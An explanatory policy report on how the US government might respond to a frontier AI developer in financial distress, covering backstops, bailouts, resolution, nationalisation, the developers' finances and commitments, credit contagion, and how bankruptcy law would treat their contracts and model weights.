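# Government backstops and takeover plans for frontier AI developers in financial distress

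## The proposals and the terms needed to judge them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training costs so much that these companies depend on investors and lenders, and since late 2025 American politicians, executives and campaigners have argued over what the government should do if that money stops. The government could lend to a failing developer, guarantee its debts, wind it down in an orderly way, take it over, or leave it to the bankruptcy courts. It could choose among these options in advance or wait for a crisis. The choice affects more than public money, because a company that expects a rescue may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and some of the risks of AI development fall on people who never invested in it.

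Google and Meta also train advanced models, but they can cover losses on AI from their other businesses. The question therefore mainly concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no other businesses that could cover such losses, and the companies tied to them by contract. Those companies include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the chips' computing power.

### Basic terms

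A firm is in financial distress when it cannot pay its debts or may soon be unable to. It may be short of cash, meaning that it owns more than it owes but cannot turn its assets into cash before its bills are due. Or it may be insolvent, meaning that its debts exceed the value of everything it owns.

Suppose a company has $80 billion of debts, $10 billion of them due this month, and only $4 billion in the bank. If its assets would sell for $100 billion given time, a loan lets it meet this month's payments and the lender gets the money back. If they would sell for only $50 billion, the company can still use a loan to delay default, but its debts exceed its assets by $30 billion and the new lender may have to bear part of that loss. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the Federal Reserve first offered banks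 as much short-term credit as they wanted. This didn't solve the problem, because many institutions had made so many bad loans that their assets no longer covered their debts.

The line is harder to draw for an AI developer. Much of its worth lies in its staff, its expected sales and its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The weights are valuable because anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. But Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The company's remaining value depends largely on forecasts of future revenue. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore look at the same accounts and disagree about whether the company was solvent, and an official deciding on an emergency loan would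 have to choose between their views.

A backstop is a standing public commitment to lend, guarantee or invest if private money fails. A bailout is public money or relief given to a firm that would otherwise fail. They differ partly in timing. A backstop works while the borrower is still healthy, because lenders charge less when they know the Treasury will cover a default. It may never cost the public anything, or it may become a bailout if the borrower stops paying. Both raise the problem of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

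A government can bail out a company without giving it money. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, distinguishes overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief or exemption from a regulation. It takes this distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block, who drew it in 1991. Block's standard example of a covert bailout is the "failing firm" defence in competition law, under which regulators may allow an otherwise unlawful merger because one of the parties is close to insolvency.

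The covert category is useful, but it is easy to apply too broadly. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the word "bailout" for a bill they consider full of giveaways to the AI sector. But easier permits help healthy builders as much as failing ones, so they may be a subsidy, and a bad one, without rescuing anyone.

### Five responses to a failing developer

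The possible responses form a scale, from no public involvement to full public ownership.

| Response | Who pays | Who controls the firm | What happens to its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Shareholders, then lenders, suppliers and other creditors | Its managers under a bankruptcy court, or a trustee | They usually lose everything |
| Emergency lending or guarantees | Taxpayers, if the firm defaults | Its existing managers, within the terms of the loan | They keep their shares, unless the terms dilute them |
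| Orderly wind-down | Shareholders and creditors first, then a public or industry fund | A public authority or its appointee | They lose most or all of their stake |
| Temporary control | Taxpayers, for as long as the firm needs support; creditors may lose too | A conservator or administrator | They lose control at once and keep whatever value is left at the end |
| Permanent public ownership | Taxpayers, who acquire the firm and then fund it | The government | They receive a price, or nothing if the firm is worthless |

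A government that refuses to rescue a company may still intervene later. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad asked the federal government for help, with the support of President Nixon and the Federal Reserve. Congress refused, and the railroad filed for bankruptcy that June. Congress then passed legislation to salvage the useful parts, which led to the creation of Amtrak, the publicly funded passenger railway, in 1971. Also in 1971, Congress helped Lockheed, a defence manufacturer deep in debt, with $250 million in loan guarantees, and in 1979 it approved $1.5 billion in guarantees for Chrysler. Loan guarantees are politically convenient because a private bank supplies the money and the public pays only if the company defaults.

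Resolution, or orderly wind-down, is a legal process in which an authority winds down or restructures a failing firm, usually a bank, while keeping its essential services running. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits up to $250,000, took it over on a Friday. By Sunday evening regulators had guaranteed every deposit, including those above the limit. First Citizens, another bank, bought the business two weeks later, and the FDIC absorbed an estimated $20 billion of losses. The Open Markets Institute calls this a covert bailout because the money protected rich, uninsured depositors. The label is fair if it refers to help for the depositors, since the bank itself did not survive. An AI developer has no depositors, but its lenders, landlords and chip suppliers could gain from public money in much the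 same way while its shareholders got nothing.

Temporary control aims to preserve the firm. In the United States it can take the form of conservatorship, under which the government runs a company for a time to keep it whole. Such control can last for years, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship since 2008. Britain has special administration, an insolvency procedure that puts continuity of an essential service ahead of creditors' interests.

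Rescues often combine several of these responses. The government first lent to General Motors and Chrysler during the financial crisis. When their finances kept deteriorating, it guided them through bankruptcy in 2009 with further public loans, so the rescue was both a bailout and a bankruptcy. The proceedings took weeks, although they can take years for much smaller firms, and the bill for the two companies came to $80 billion.

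### The "backstop" exchange of November 2025

The argument over backstops for AI developers began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, discussed the financing of AI chips in an interview with Sarah Krouse of the Wall Street Journal. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, Friar said that OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support, and spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She explained that such a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing and raises the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that the buyer can fund with debt. Krouse asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied, "Exactly."

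Friar was describing cheaper credit for a company that was still expanding, not a rescue. But a guarantee that lets a company borrow more for each dollar its owners invest also increases the debt the public would have to cover if the company failed. Many listeners heard a request for a bailout. Later that day Friar wrote on LinkedIn that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that industry and government should both help build industrial capacity.

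David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered on 6 November in a post that Gizmodo reported, writing, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his reason, which was that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a long statement. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) leads with his sentence "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." CIOL (2025), a technology news site, quotes more of the statement, including "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." Altman did see a place for public money elsewhere. Governments might build and own computing capacity for their own purposes, and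 OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. On 7 November unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. On 27 October, OpenAI had written to the White House asking for a wider tax credit and for grants, loans or loan guarantees. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter of 18 November on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025), treated the guarantees as support for OpenAI's own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) describes them as aid for manufacturers of transformers, cables and other grid equipment, and the passage it quotes, on shortening the wait for grid components, supports that reading. However, OpenAI explicitly asked for the tax credit to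 cover "AI data centers". The company could therefore truthfully deny seeking guarantees for its data centres while asking for another kind of public support for them.

Within weeks Sacks complicated the refusal. He wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of American GDP growth, and added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Critics took this as an opening for a rescue. The next day he said he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout", Asianet Newsable reported. Sacks left his position in March 2026 and has since made the economic claim more strongly. In May Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter and that stopping its progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

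The two statements are consistent in principle, since one company can fail while investment in the industry continues. But in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that OpenAI could collapse without bringing down the rest of the industry, because so many deals involve it and investors' confidence in AI depends so heavily on it.

### Commercial failure and catastrophic accident

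People who ask whether the government would stand behind an AI developer may be thinking of a commercial failure, in which the company cannot pay its creditors, or a catastrophic accident, in which its technology does more harm than the company could ever pay for. For example, the technology might enable a cyberattack that disables a country's infrastructure.

Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the transcript of an interview recorded less than three weeks before Friar's remark, mixes insurance against accidents with the rescue of failing companies. The economist Tyler Cowen asked about accidents, and whether the federal government would come to insure AI companies as it insures nuclear power plants. Altman cited "various financial crises" and said that, given the likely economic weight of AI, "the government ends up as the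 insurer of last resort", though not by writing actual policies. Cowen answered that a last resort was inevitable and that the danger was the government becoming the insurer of first resort. By then it was no longer clear which kind of protection they meant. In his November statement, according to CIOL, Altman separated the two, saying that the market should deal with a failed business, while the state has a role in catastrophes that only a government could handle.

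It makes sense to treat financial failure separately from accidents because they harm different people. A bankrupt developer's losses fall mostly on shareholders, lenders, suppliers and customers, who chose to deal with it and could have asked for better terms. The victims of an accident may never have heard of the company, which may be highly profitable at the time. Public money after an accident can go to the victims and to containing the damage without rescuing the developer or its owners. The legal tools also differ. Nuclear operators in the United States carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident through an industry pool, and a federal statute caps their total liability, but none of this would help a reactor's owner repay a bank loan.

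Still, either kind of failure can cause the other. Claims after an accident could bankrupt a developer. A developer running out of money might cut its safety work or guard its model weights less carefully, and stolen weights would remain usable long after the company had closed.

### The main positions

The simplest position is to let developers fail. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to commit in advance to refusing public funds for developers under any circumstance. Albergotti views the industry more favorably but reaches a similar conclusion, seeing a benefit in the dispersal of talent when a company fails.

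Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. Their research operations would become something like national laboratories, their computing would become a public utility, and investors and executives would get no golden parachute. Other proposals would give the public a stake in developers that are still thriving. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders made such a proposal and that Sacks opposed it, although President Trump spoke favourably of the general idea.

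A government could instead let the company fail and buy its useful assets, such as data centres, chips or the model weights. Leicht does not propose this, but lends it some support by arguing that computing power and skilled staff would be fairly easy to redeploy after a crash. If so, private buyers might take most of the assets, and the state would need to bid only for those it did not want others to own.

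Open support for a backstop is rarer and comes with conditions. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, called the idea "not as insane as it sounds" if one accepts that the AI race with China is existential.

The last position is to decide, before any developer is in trouble, which of its services must continue, who may take charge of the weights, and who bears the losses. Bank regulators require similar plans, called resolution plans or living wills, which set out how a firm could fail in an orderly way. In her letter, Warren asked the White House, with evident suspicion, whether anyone there had prepared a plan for a backstop. But a plan for failure need not include a promise of money. It could instead provide that the owners lose everything while the computers keep running and the weights remain secure.

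## How a frontier AI developer could run out of money, and who would lose

An independent AI developer gets its cash from customers and investors. Customers pay subscriptions or a fee for each use, and since February 2026 OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT. Most of the money goes to computing. Part of that cost rises and falls with demand, because every answer takes time on a chip. But the developer pays to train a new model months before that model earns anything, and must soon start on the next. To secure enough chips at a bearable price, developers also reserve capacity years ahead, often under contracts that require them to pay even if they don't need it.

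A developer can lose money for years without being in distress, as long as investors cover its losses. It risks distress when those losses grow faster than investors' willingness to cover them.

### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed its finances in autumn 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing of 2 November, which put revenue for July to September at $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without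 the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The underlying business had improved quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, and about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment. But quarterly growth then fell from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter sales by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

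Against this income, Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and spread over roughly two decades. They include $121.3 billion for Google's cloud business. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully added up seven of the large contracts to $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%. Its deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave at 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital.

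Anthropic can pay its bills for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its November share sale raised another $91.6 billion before fees, and seven companies bought $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). The seven included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips, so part of the new money may go back to these investors as payment for their products.

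OpenAI is in a weaker position. It is still private, and its figures reach the public mostly through reports of what it tells investors. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). The Financial Times gives a higher estimate of the loss, $13.5 billion, which includes pay in shares. That may explain the difference.

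On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds what it takes in, leaving out money from investors and lenders. OpenAI was then trying to raise $20 billion, enough to cover six months of its expected cash burn in 2027, and had given investors more time to decide (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It had no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If that figure is right, OpenAI must pay a similar amount to Anthropic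 in a much shorter time.

### What slower growth does to fixed commitments

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to $105 billion, and still expects to burn $40 billion. If all revenue is received as cash, that implies spending of about $145 billion. If sales fall short of the forecast and OpenAI cannot cut its spending in time, it would burn more than $40 billion.

| Revenue growth in 2027 | Revenue | Spending | Cash burn |
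|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, as forecast | $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion |
| Doubles | $70 billion | $145 billion | $75 billion |
| Grows by half | $52.5 billion | $145 billion | $92.5 billion |

In the middle row, OpenAI would double its sales and still need an extra $35 billion if its costs stayed as forecast. Some costs would fall, because serving fewer customers than forecast takes less computing. If OpenAI saved 30 cents for every dollar of missing revenue, it would burn $64.5 billion instead of $75 billion. It might save less if it had already reserved the chips. It would also have to ask for more money just after missing its forecast, when investors had the most reason to refuse.

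The forecast tripling of revenue is more plausible than it sounds. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, so 2027 sales would have to average a little over twice that pace to meet the forecast. But the October figure was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, which is a reason for caution.

Anthropic is much further from running out of money. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If its sales stopped growing and new contracts pushed its spending to $120 billion a year, it would burn $52 billion a year. The roughly $264 billion from its September reserves and November share sales would then last about five years, or possibly less, because that sum includes a credit line that lenders could withhold in a crisis. Even so, the $895 billion headline figure is a poor guide to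 how close the company is to default. Averaged over two decades, it is about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's present sales, although the payments will not fall evenly.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, does not face these financial pressures on its own, because lenders to Google can rely on the earnings of the whole company, including search and advertising. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. If Gemini sold poorly, Google might cut DeepMind's budget but would still pay its bills. Even wealthy parent companies have limited resources, however. The rating agency S&P has changed its outlook for Meta to negative, and Google would lose money if Anthropic, its customer, stopped paying.

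### Who would bear the losses

Shareholders would lose first, because the law ranks their claims last. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, and since November anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy them. A collapse would therefore hurt ordinary savers as well as venture capitalists. But shareholders who have not borrowed to invest can lose only their investment, so their losses would not leave anyone else unpaid.

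The cloud companies that rent out computing power have more complicated exposures, because many also invest in their customers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such circular deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by IMF staff (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), reports that the funded companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and promised their backers $1.4 trillion of revenue in later years, or about $1.47 for every dollar of funding. If a developer defaults, its supplier may lose both its investment and the expected sales.

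The supplier could recover part of the contract's value by renting the chips to someone else. A cloud company that expected $10 billion a year and finds a new tenant at $7 billion loses $3 billion a year, plus the rent for any months when the chips sit idle. But other suppliers may be looking for tenants too. In December, The Information was already running headlines about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

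Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are less able to absorb losses. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). One of CoreWeave's loans also runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the company must find new business to finish repaying it. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, which moves risk from CoreWeave's lenders to Nvidia. Nvidia has taken on a larger risk by guaranteeing up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus built for OpenAI (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*).

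Companies that exist only to own a data centre owe much of the debt. Such a vehicle borrows to build the data centre, leases it to a technology company and repays its lenders from the rent. Meta owns 20% of the venture behind Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The vehicle, called Beignet, borrowed roughly $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. Schmedders cites an estimate that it will have $1.12 in cash for every dollar due, so a fall of about 11% in that cash would use up the margin. Meta can leave when the lease comes up for renewal every four years, but it must then make up the shortfall if the assets sell for less than an agreed floor.

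If OpenAI defaulted, a vehicle with OpenAI as its tenant would lose its rent unless a guarantor paid instead. The default would not stop Meta from paying its own rent. Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that these arrangements can be so intricate that when one part goes wrong, the losses reach insurers as well as lenders.

The vehicles and neoclouds borrow from bond funds and from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, along with CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager, helped lend CoreWeave $7.5 billion. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that the word "private" can mislead, because private credit funds invest on behalf of retirement accounts, pension schemes and life insurers.

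Life insurers matter because a form of rescue already exists for their customers. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) worries that private equity firms unload bad loans onto the life insurers they own. If an insurer becomes insolvent, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. The funds raise money mainly by charging the surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct some of the charge from their taxes. Taxpayers could thus pay a small part of an AI developer's losses without any official deciding to help the industry. Dayen goes too far in suggesting that the funds cover all of a failed insurer's liabilities, since state laws cap what each policyholder can recover.

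### Credit stress from October to December 2026

Lenders had begun to price in the risk of default before any large developer defaulted. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and a yield this high usually means investors fear default. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for CoreWeave's chance of defaulting within five years.

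Analysts usually derive such figures from market prices, and a calculation with rough assumptions gives a similar one. Suppose government bonds pay 5%, so CoreWeave's lenders want 11 percentage points more, and the lenders expect to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default. An 18% chance of default each year would justify the extra yield, since 0.18 × 0.60 is about 0.11. The chance of surviving five such years is 0.82⁵, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of default. But investors also want a reward for bearing risk and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell, so the real odds are probably lower than 63%, though still alarming.

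Other lenders were pulling back too. By late October the bond manager Pimco had sold about half of its roughly $18 billion of debt in Meta's data centre and $10 billion in one for Oracle. S&P lowered its outlook for both Meta and the vehicles financing two of Meta's sites. Morgan Stanley expected companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Lenders were asking for higher yields and stricter terms.

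Borrowers and companies that investors trusted could still raise money. Anthropic completed one of the largest share sales in history in the same month that OpenAI struggled to close a much smaller round. One investor in both told the Financial Times that their valuations should be more than 20% apart. Even Minevich, who is pessimistic about the industry's finances, judged in November that conditions fell short of a debt crisis.

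### Contagion without depositors

Ramzanali fears that an AI crash could resemble 2008, when trouble in housing became a crisis of the whole financial system. Banks are especially prone to such crises because they owe depositors money on demand but have lent much of it out in long-term loans. A depositor who suspects trouble has good reason to withdraw before everyone else does, so fear alone can bring down a solvent bank. To repay depositors, the bank sells assets in a hurry, which lowers their price and makes other banks with similar assets look weaker.

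An AI developer has no depositors who can suddenly withdraw their money. Its shareholders can sell their shares but cannot demand the company's cash, and its lenders must generally wait until payment is due unless the company breaks the terms of a loan. Investors can refuse to provide new money, and key staff can leave, but OpenAI's slow funding round suggests that this happens over months. That gives officials and creditors time to prepare, which a bank's rescuers often lack.

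Despite this objection, a weaker argument for contagion holds, because losses can spread without a run. Vamvakidis and Wu explain how stress at a developer would lower its suppliers' expected revenue, and therefore the value of debt that depends on that revenue. Schmedders argues that losses could spread without a default. If a few large technology companies cut their spending plans, investors could mark down shares, bonds and private loans at the same time, and then refuse to refinance other borrowers. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November.

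Direct-lending funds could face something close to a run, because they have promised credit that borrowers can draw on demand. A company that expects credit to become scarce has a reason to draw its full allowance at once, and if many do so, the fund may run short of cash. Banks have growing links to these funds. In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. That scenario is a general downturn, not the failure of an AI developer, so it shows how vulnerable some banks would be to a shock but provides little evidence on whether AI would cause one.

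The fall in share prices is partial evidence about whether losses in AI would cause a general credit crisis. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, and no such crisis had followed by the start of December. The dot-com crash was more severe. By Ramzanali's account, the Nasdaq fell 80%, the stock market lost $8.3 trillion and the United States entered a recession, but the banking system did not collapse. Ramzanali expects a worse outcome this time because of the scale of AI investment and the debt behind it.

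Part of that case is out of date. Ramzanali wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic expected to make a small profit no sooner than 2029, but the company made an operating profit the next quarter. The gap between investment and income is still wide, however. The paper cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of annual revenue to justify its spending on infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, or about a sixth of what is needed. Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, so the industry's shortfall is smaller than this suggests, though probably still large.

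The evidence therefore gives more reason to fear tighter credit and a painful recession than a sudden collapse. One developer's default would do the most harm if investors took it as a sign that the whole industry was in trouble. In that case, the government could lend to sound banks or protect insurance policyholders without rescuing the developer, though politicians might choose to rescue it anyway.

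### Losing the service

Users can also lose a developer's service while its finances are sound. In June 2026, during a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, the American government required the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The models returned on 1 July, but a bankrupt developer's models might not return.

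A developer could also default on its debts while its service continued, if a court or a buyer kept paying for the computers. Someone would probably want to, because existing customers can bring in more than it costs to serve them even when the company as a whole is losing money.

How fast users could switch depends on what they do with the model. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can open a rival's website the same day. A software company that sends requests to a model over the internet may need to change only a few lines of code, but must then check that the new model works as well as the old one. A bank or a ministry may also need security approval and a new contract, which could plausibly take months. Anthropic's growth suggests that large customers can take up a new supplier quickly. The number of customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the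 twelve months to September 2026. However, those customers chose when to sign up, and many may have kept their old supplier too.

Foreign governments have a harder problem, because the same export rules could cut off their access to another American model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as one hedge. A government with a copy and suitable computers can keep using the model after its developer closes. However, open-weight models perform worse on the most demanding tasks. In a British and American government test in July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Newer open-weight models have since appeared, and the gap may matter little for routine office work.

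A sudden closure would also send millions of users to the remaining providers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was paying a steep premium for computing power at short notice, which suggests that little was spare. By December some servers were unsold, and rivals could also rent the failed developer's data centres. But they might need weeks or months to adapt their models to different chips. Meanwhile, they might have to ration access or raise prices.

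## What ordinary bankruptcy would do with a frontier AI developer

If a developer ran out of money and nobody rescued it, its directors would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code. A company in Chapter 11 keeps operating under a court's supervision while it negotiates new terms with its creditors or sells its business. The main alternative is Chapter 7, in which a trustee takes over, usually closes the company, and sells what it owns.

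No frontier developer has been through either procedure, so lawyers writing on the subject are often predicting from general rules. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and provide it to customers, as frontier developers do. The law firm Baker Donelson describes the Chapter 7 case of Builder.ai's parent, filed in June 2025, as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), that case did little to advance the law because it centred on alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI.

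Character.ai, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is better evidence because it has auctioned AI models and millions of user accounts under a bankruptcy judge's supervision. It filed under Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt, which it blamed on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. However, the company is tiny compared with OpenAI, and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm probably put off some buyers.

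A much larger, hypothetical developer illustrates how the steps fit together. It burns $40 billion of cash a year, as OpenAI expects to in 2027. It owes $20 billion to lenders whose loans are secured by its assets and $25 billion to unsecured bondholders. It has also promised to pay a cloud company $15 billion a year for the next ten years.

### Filing and the halt on claims

As soon as the developer files, an automatic stay stops creditors from suing it, seizing its assets or collecting old debts. Its managers normally remain in charge, but must run the company for the benefit of its creditors. They still have to pay for whatever the company uses after filing. A supplier generally cannot end a contract just because its customer has gone bankrupt, so a cloud company could not cut off the developer's access to chips over bills from before the filing, as long as the developer paid for its use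 after that date.

All of this is settled law, and it has kept very large companies running. WorldCom, whose network carried much of America's internet traffic, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 and emerged in April 2004 as MCI. United Airlines kept flying through more than three years of Chapter 11.

The stay does not extend a contract that expires, so a developer relying on short-term computing contracts could lose capacity during the case. A supplier can also ask the judge to lift the stay if it has good reason to fear that the developer won't pay. Utilities face an extra rule against cutting off bankrupt customers, but Congress wrote it with services such as electricity in mind. Whether the rule covers AI vendors is an emerging question, according to Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026). It is similarly unclear whether the rule covers the cloud companies that supply them.

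### Emergency financing

A developer in bankruptcy would need new money almost at once. A court can encourage lenders by ruling that the company must repay a new loan before its older debts. A developer burning $40 billion a year would need about $10 billion for three months in court. The chemicals company LyondellBasell raised roughly $8 billion for its bankruptcy in 2009, which was then the most private lenders had provided for a bankruptcy, and part of it replaced older loans. General Motors had to borrow from governments. A government that refused to save a developer before it filed for bankruptcy might therefore face a second request for money within days.

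Private lenders would want collateral, and the developer's most distinctive asset is a set of weights that may lose most of its value within months. Chafetz and colleagues expect companies to struggle to borrow when it is unclear what they own. Lenders in bankruptcy cases usually set a strict budget and a deadline for selling the business. They would have little reason to fund safety research that could not help repay them by then. If no one lends, the case is likely to become a Chapter 7 liquidation, and the developer's service could stop while the trustee looks for a buyer.

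### Keeping or rejecting contracts

A company in Chapter 11 can choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must make up any missed payments and show that it can meet future ones. If it rejects one, it stops performing, and the other side receives a claim for damages that ranks with ordinary unsecured debt. The power to reject contracts may be the most useful one that bankruptcy gives a developer. In Chapter 11, Anthropic could reject even the $441 billion of computing contracts that it cannot cancel today.

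Suppose the imaginary developer rejects its computing contract and the cloud company finds a new customer at half the price. The cloud company loses $7.5 billion a year for ten years, so its claim is $75 billion. But if the contract counts as a lease of a building, the Code limits the claim to the rent for 15% of the remaining term, with a minimum of one year and a maximum of three. In this case the limit is a year and a half's rent, or $22.5 billion. A judge might have to decide whether a data-centre deal is a lease or a service, and the decision would change the claim by more than $50 billion.

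Licences for training data are harder to keep. Courts have often held that a company cannot transfer a non-exclusive intellectual property licence without the owner's consent. Some courts won't let a bankrupt company keep such a licence even for its own use. According to Morgan Lewis, the federal appeals courts covering Delaware and California both follow this stricter rule. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so they would face it in either state. The rule in Texas is more lenient, and a developer with a Texas subsidiary might be able to file there instead.

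A developer that lost its data licences would still have the model it had trained on the data. But courts have not decided whether it could lawfully keep using the weights (Spencer Fane, *The New Distressed Asset*, 2026).

Customers would have little protection. The Code lets a bankrupt firm's licensees keep using the technology they licensed, and Microsoft could probably rely on this to keep its rights to OpenAI's models. But most customers have no copy of the model, and the Code does not require a bankrupt developer to keep running it for them.

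### Selling the weights

The developer can reorganise or sell the business. In a reorganisation, its creditors vote on a plan and often receive shares in the surviving company. A sale is usually faster, which matters when the main asset is going out of date. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a court approve a sale "free and clear" of the seller's debts. The section has no special rule for model weights, so a court could approve their sale to the highest bidder as it would for other trade secrets.

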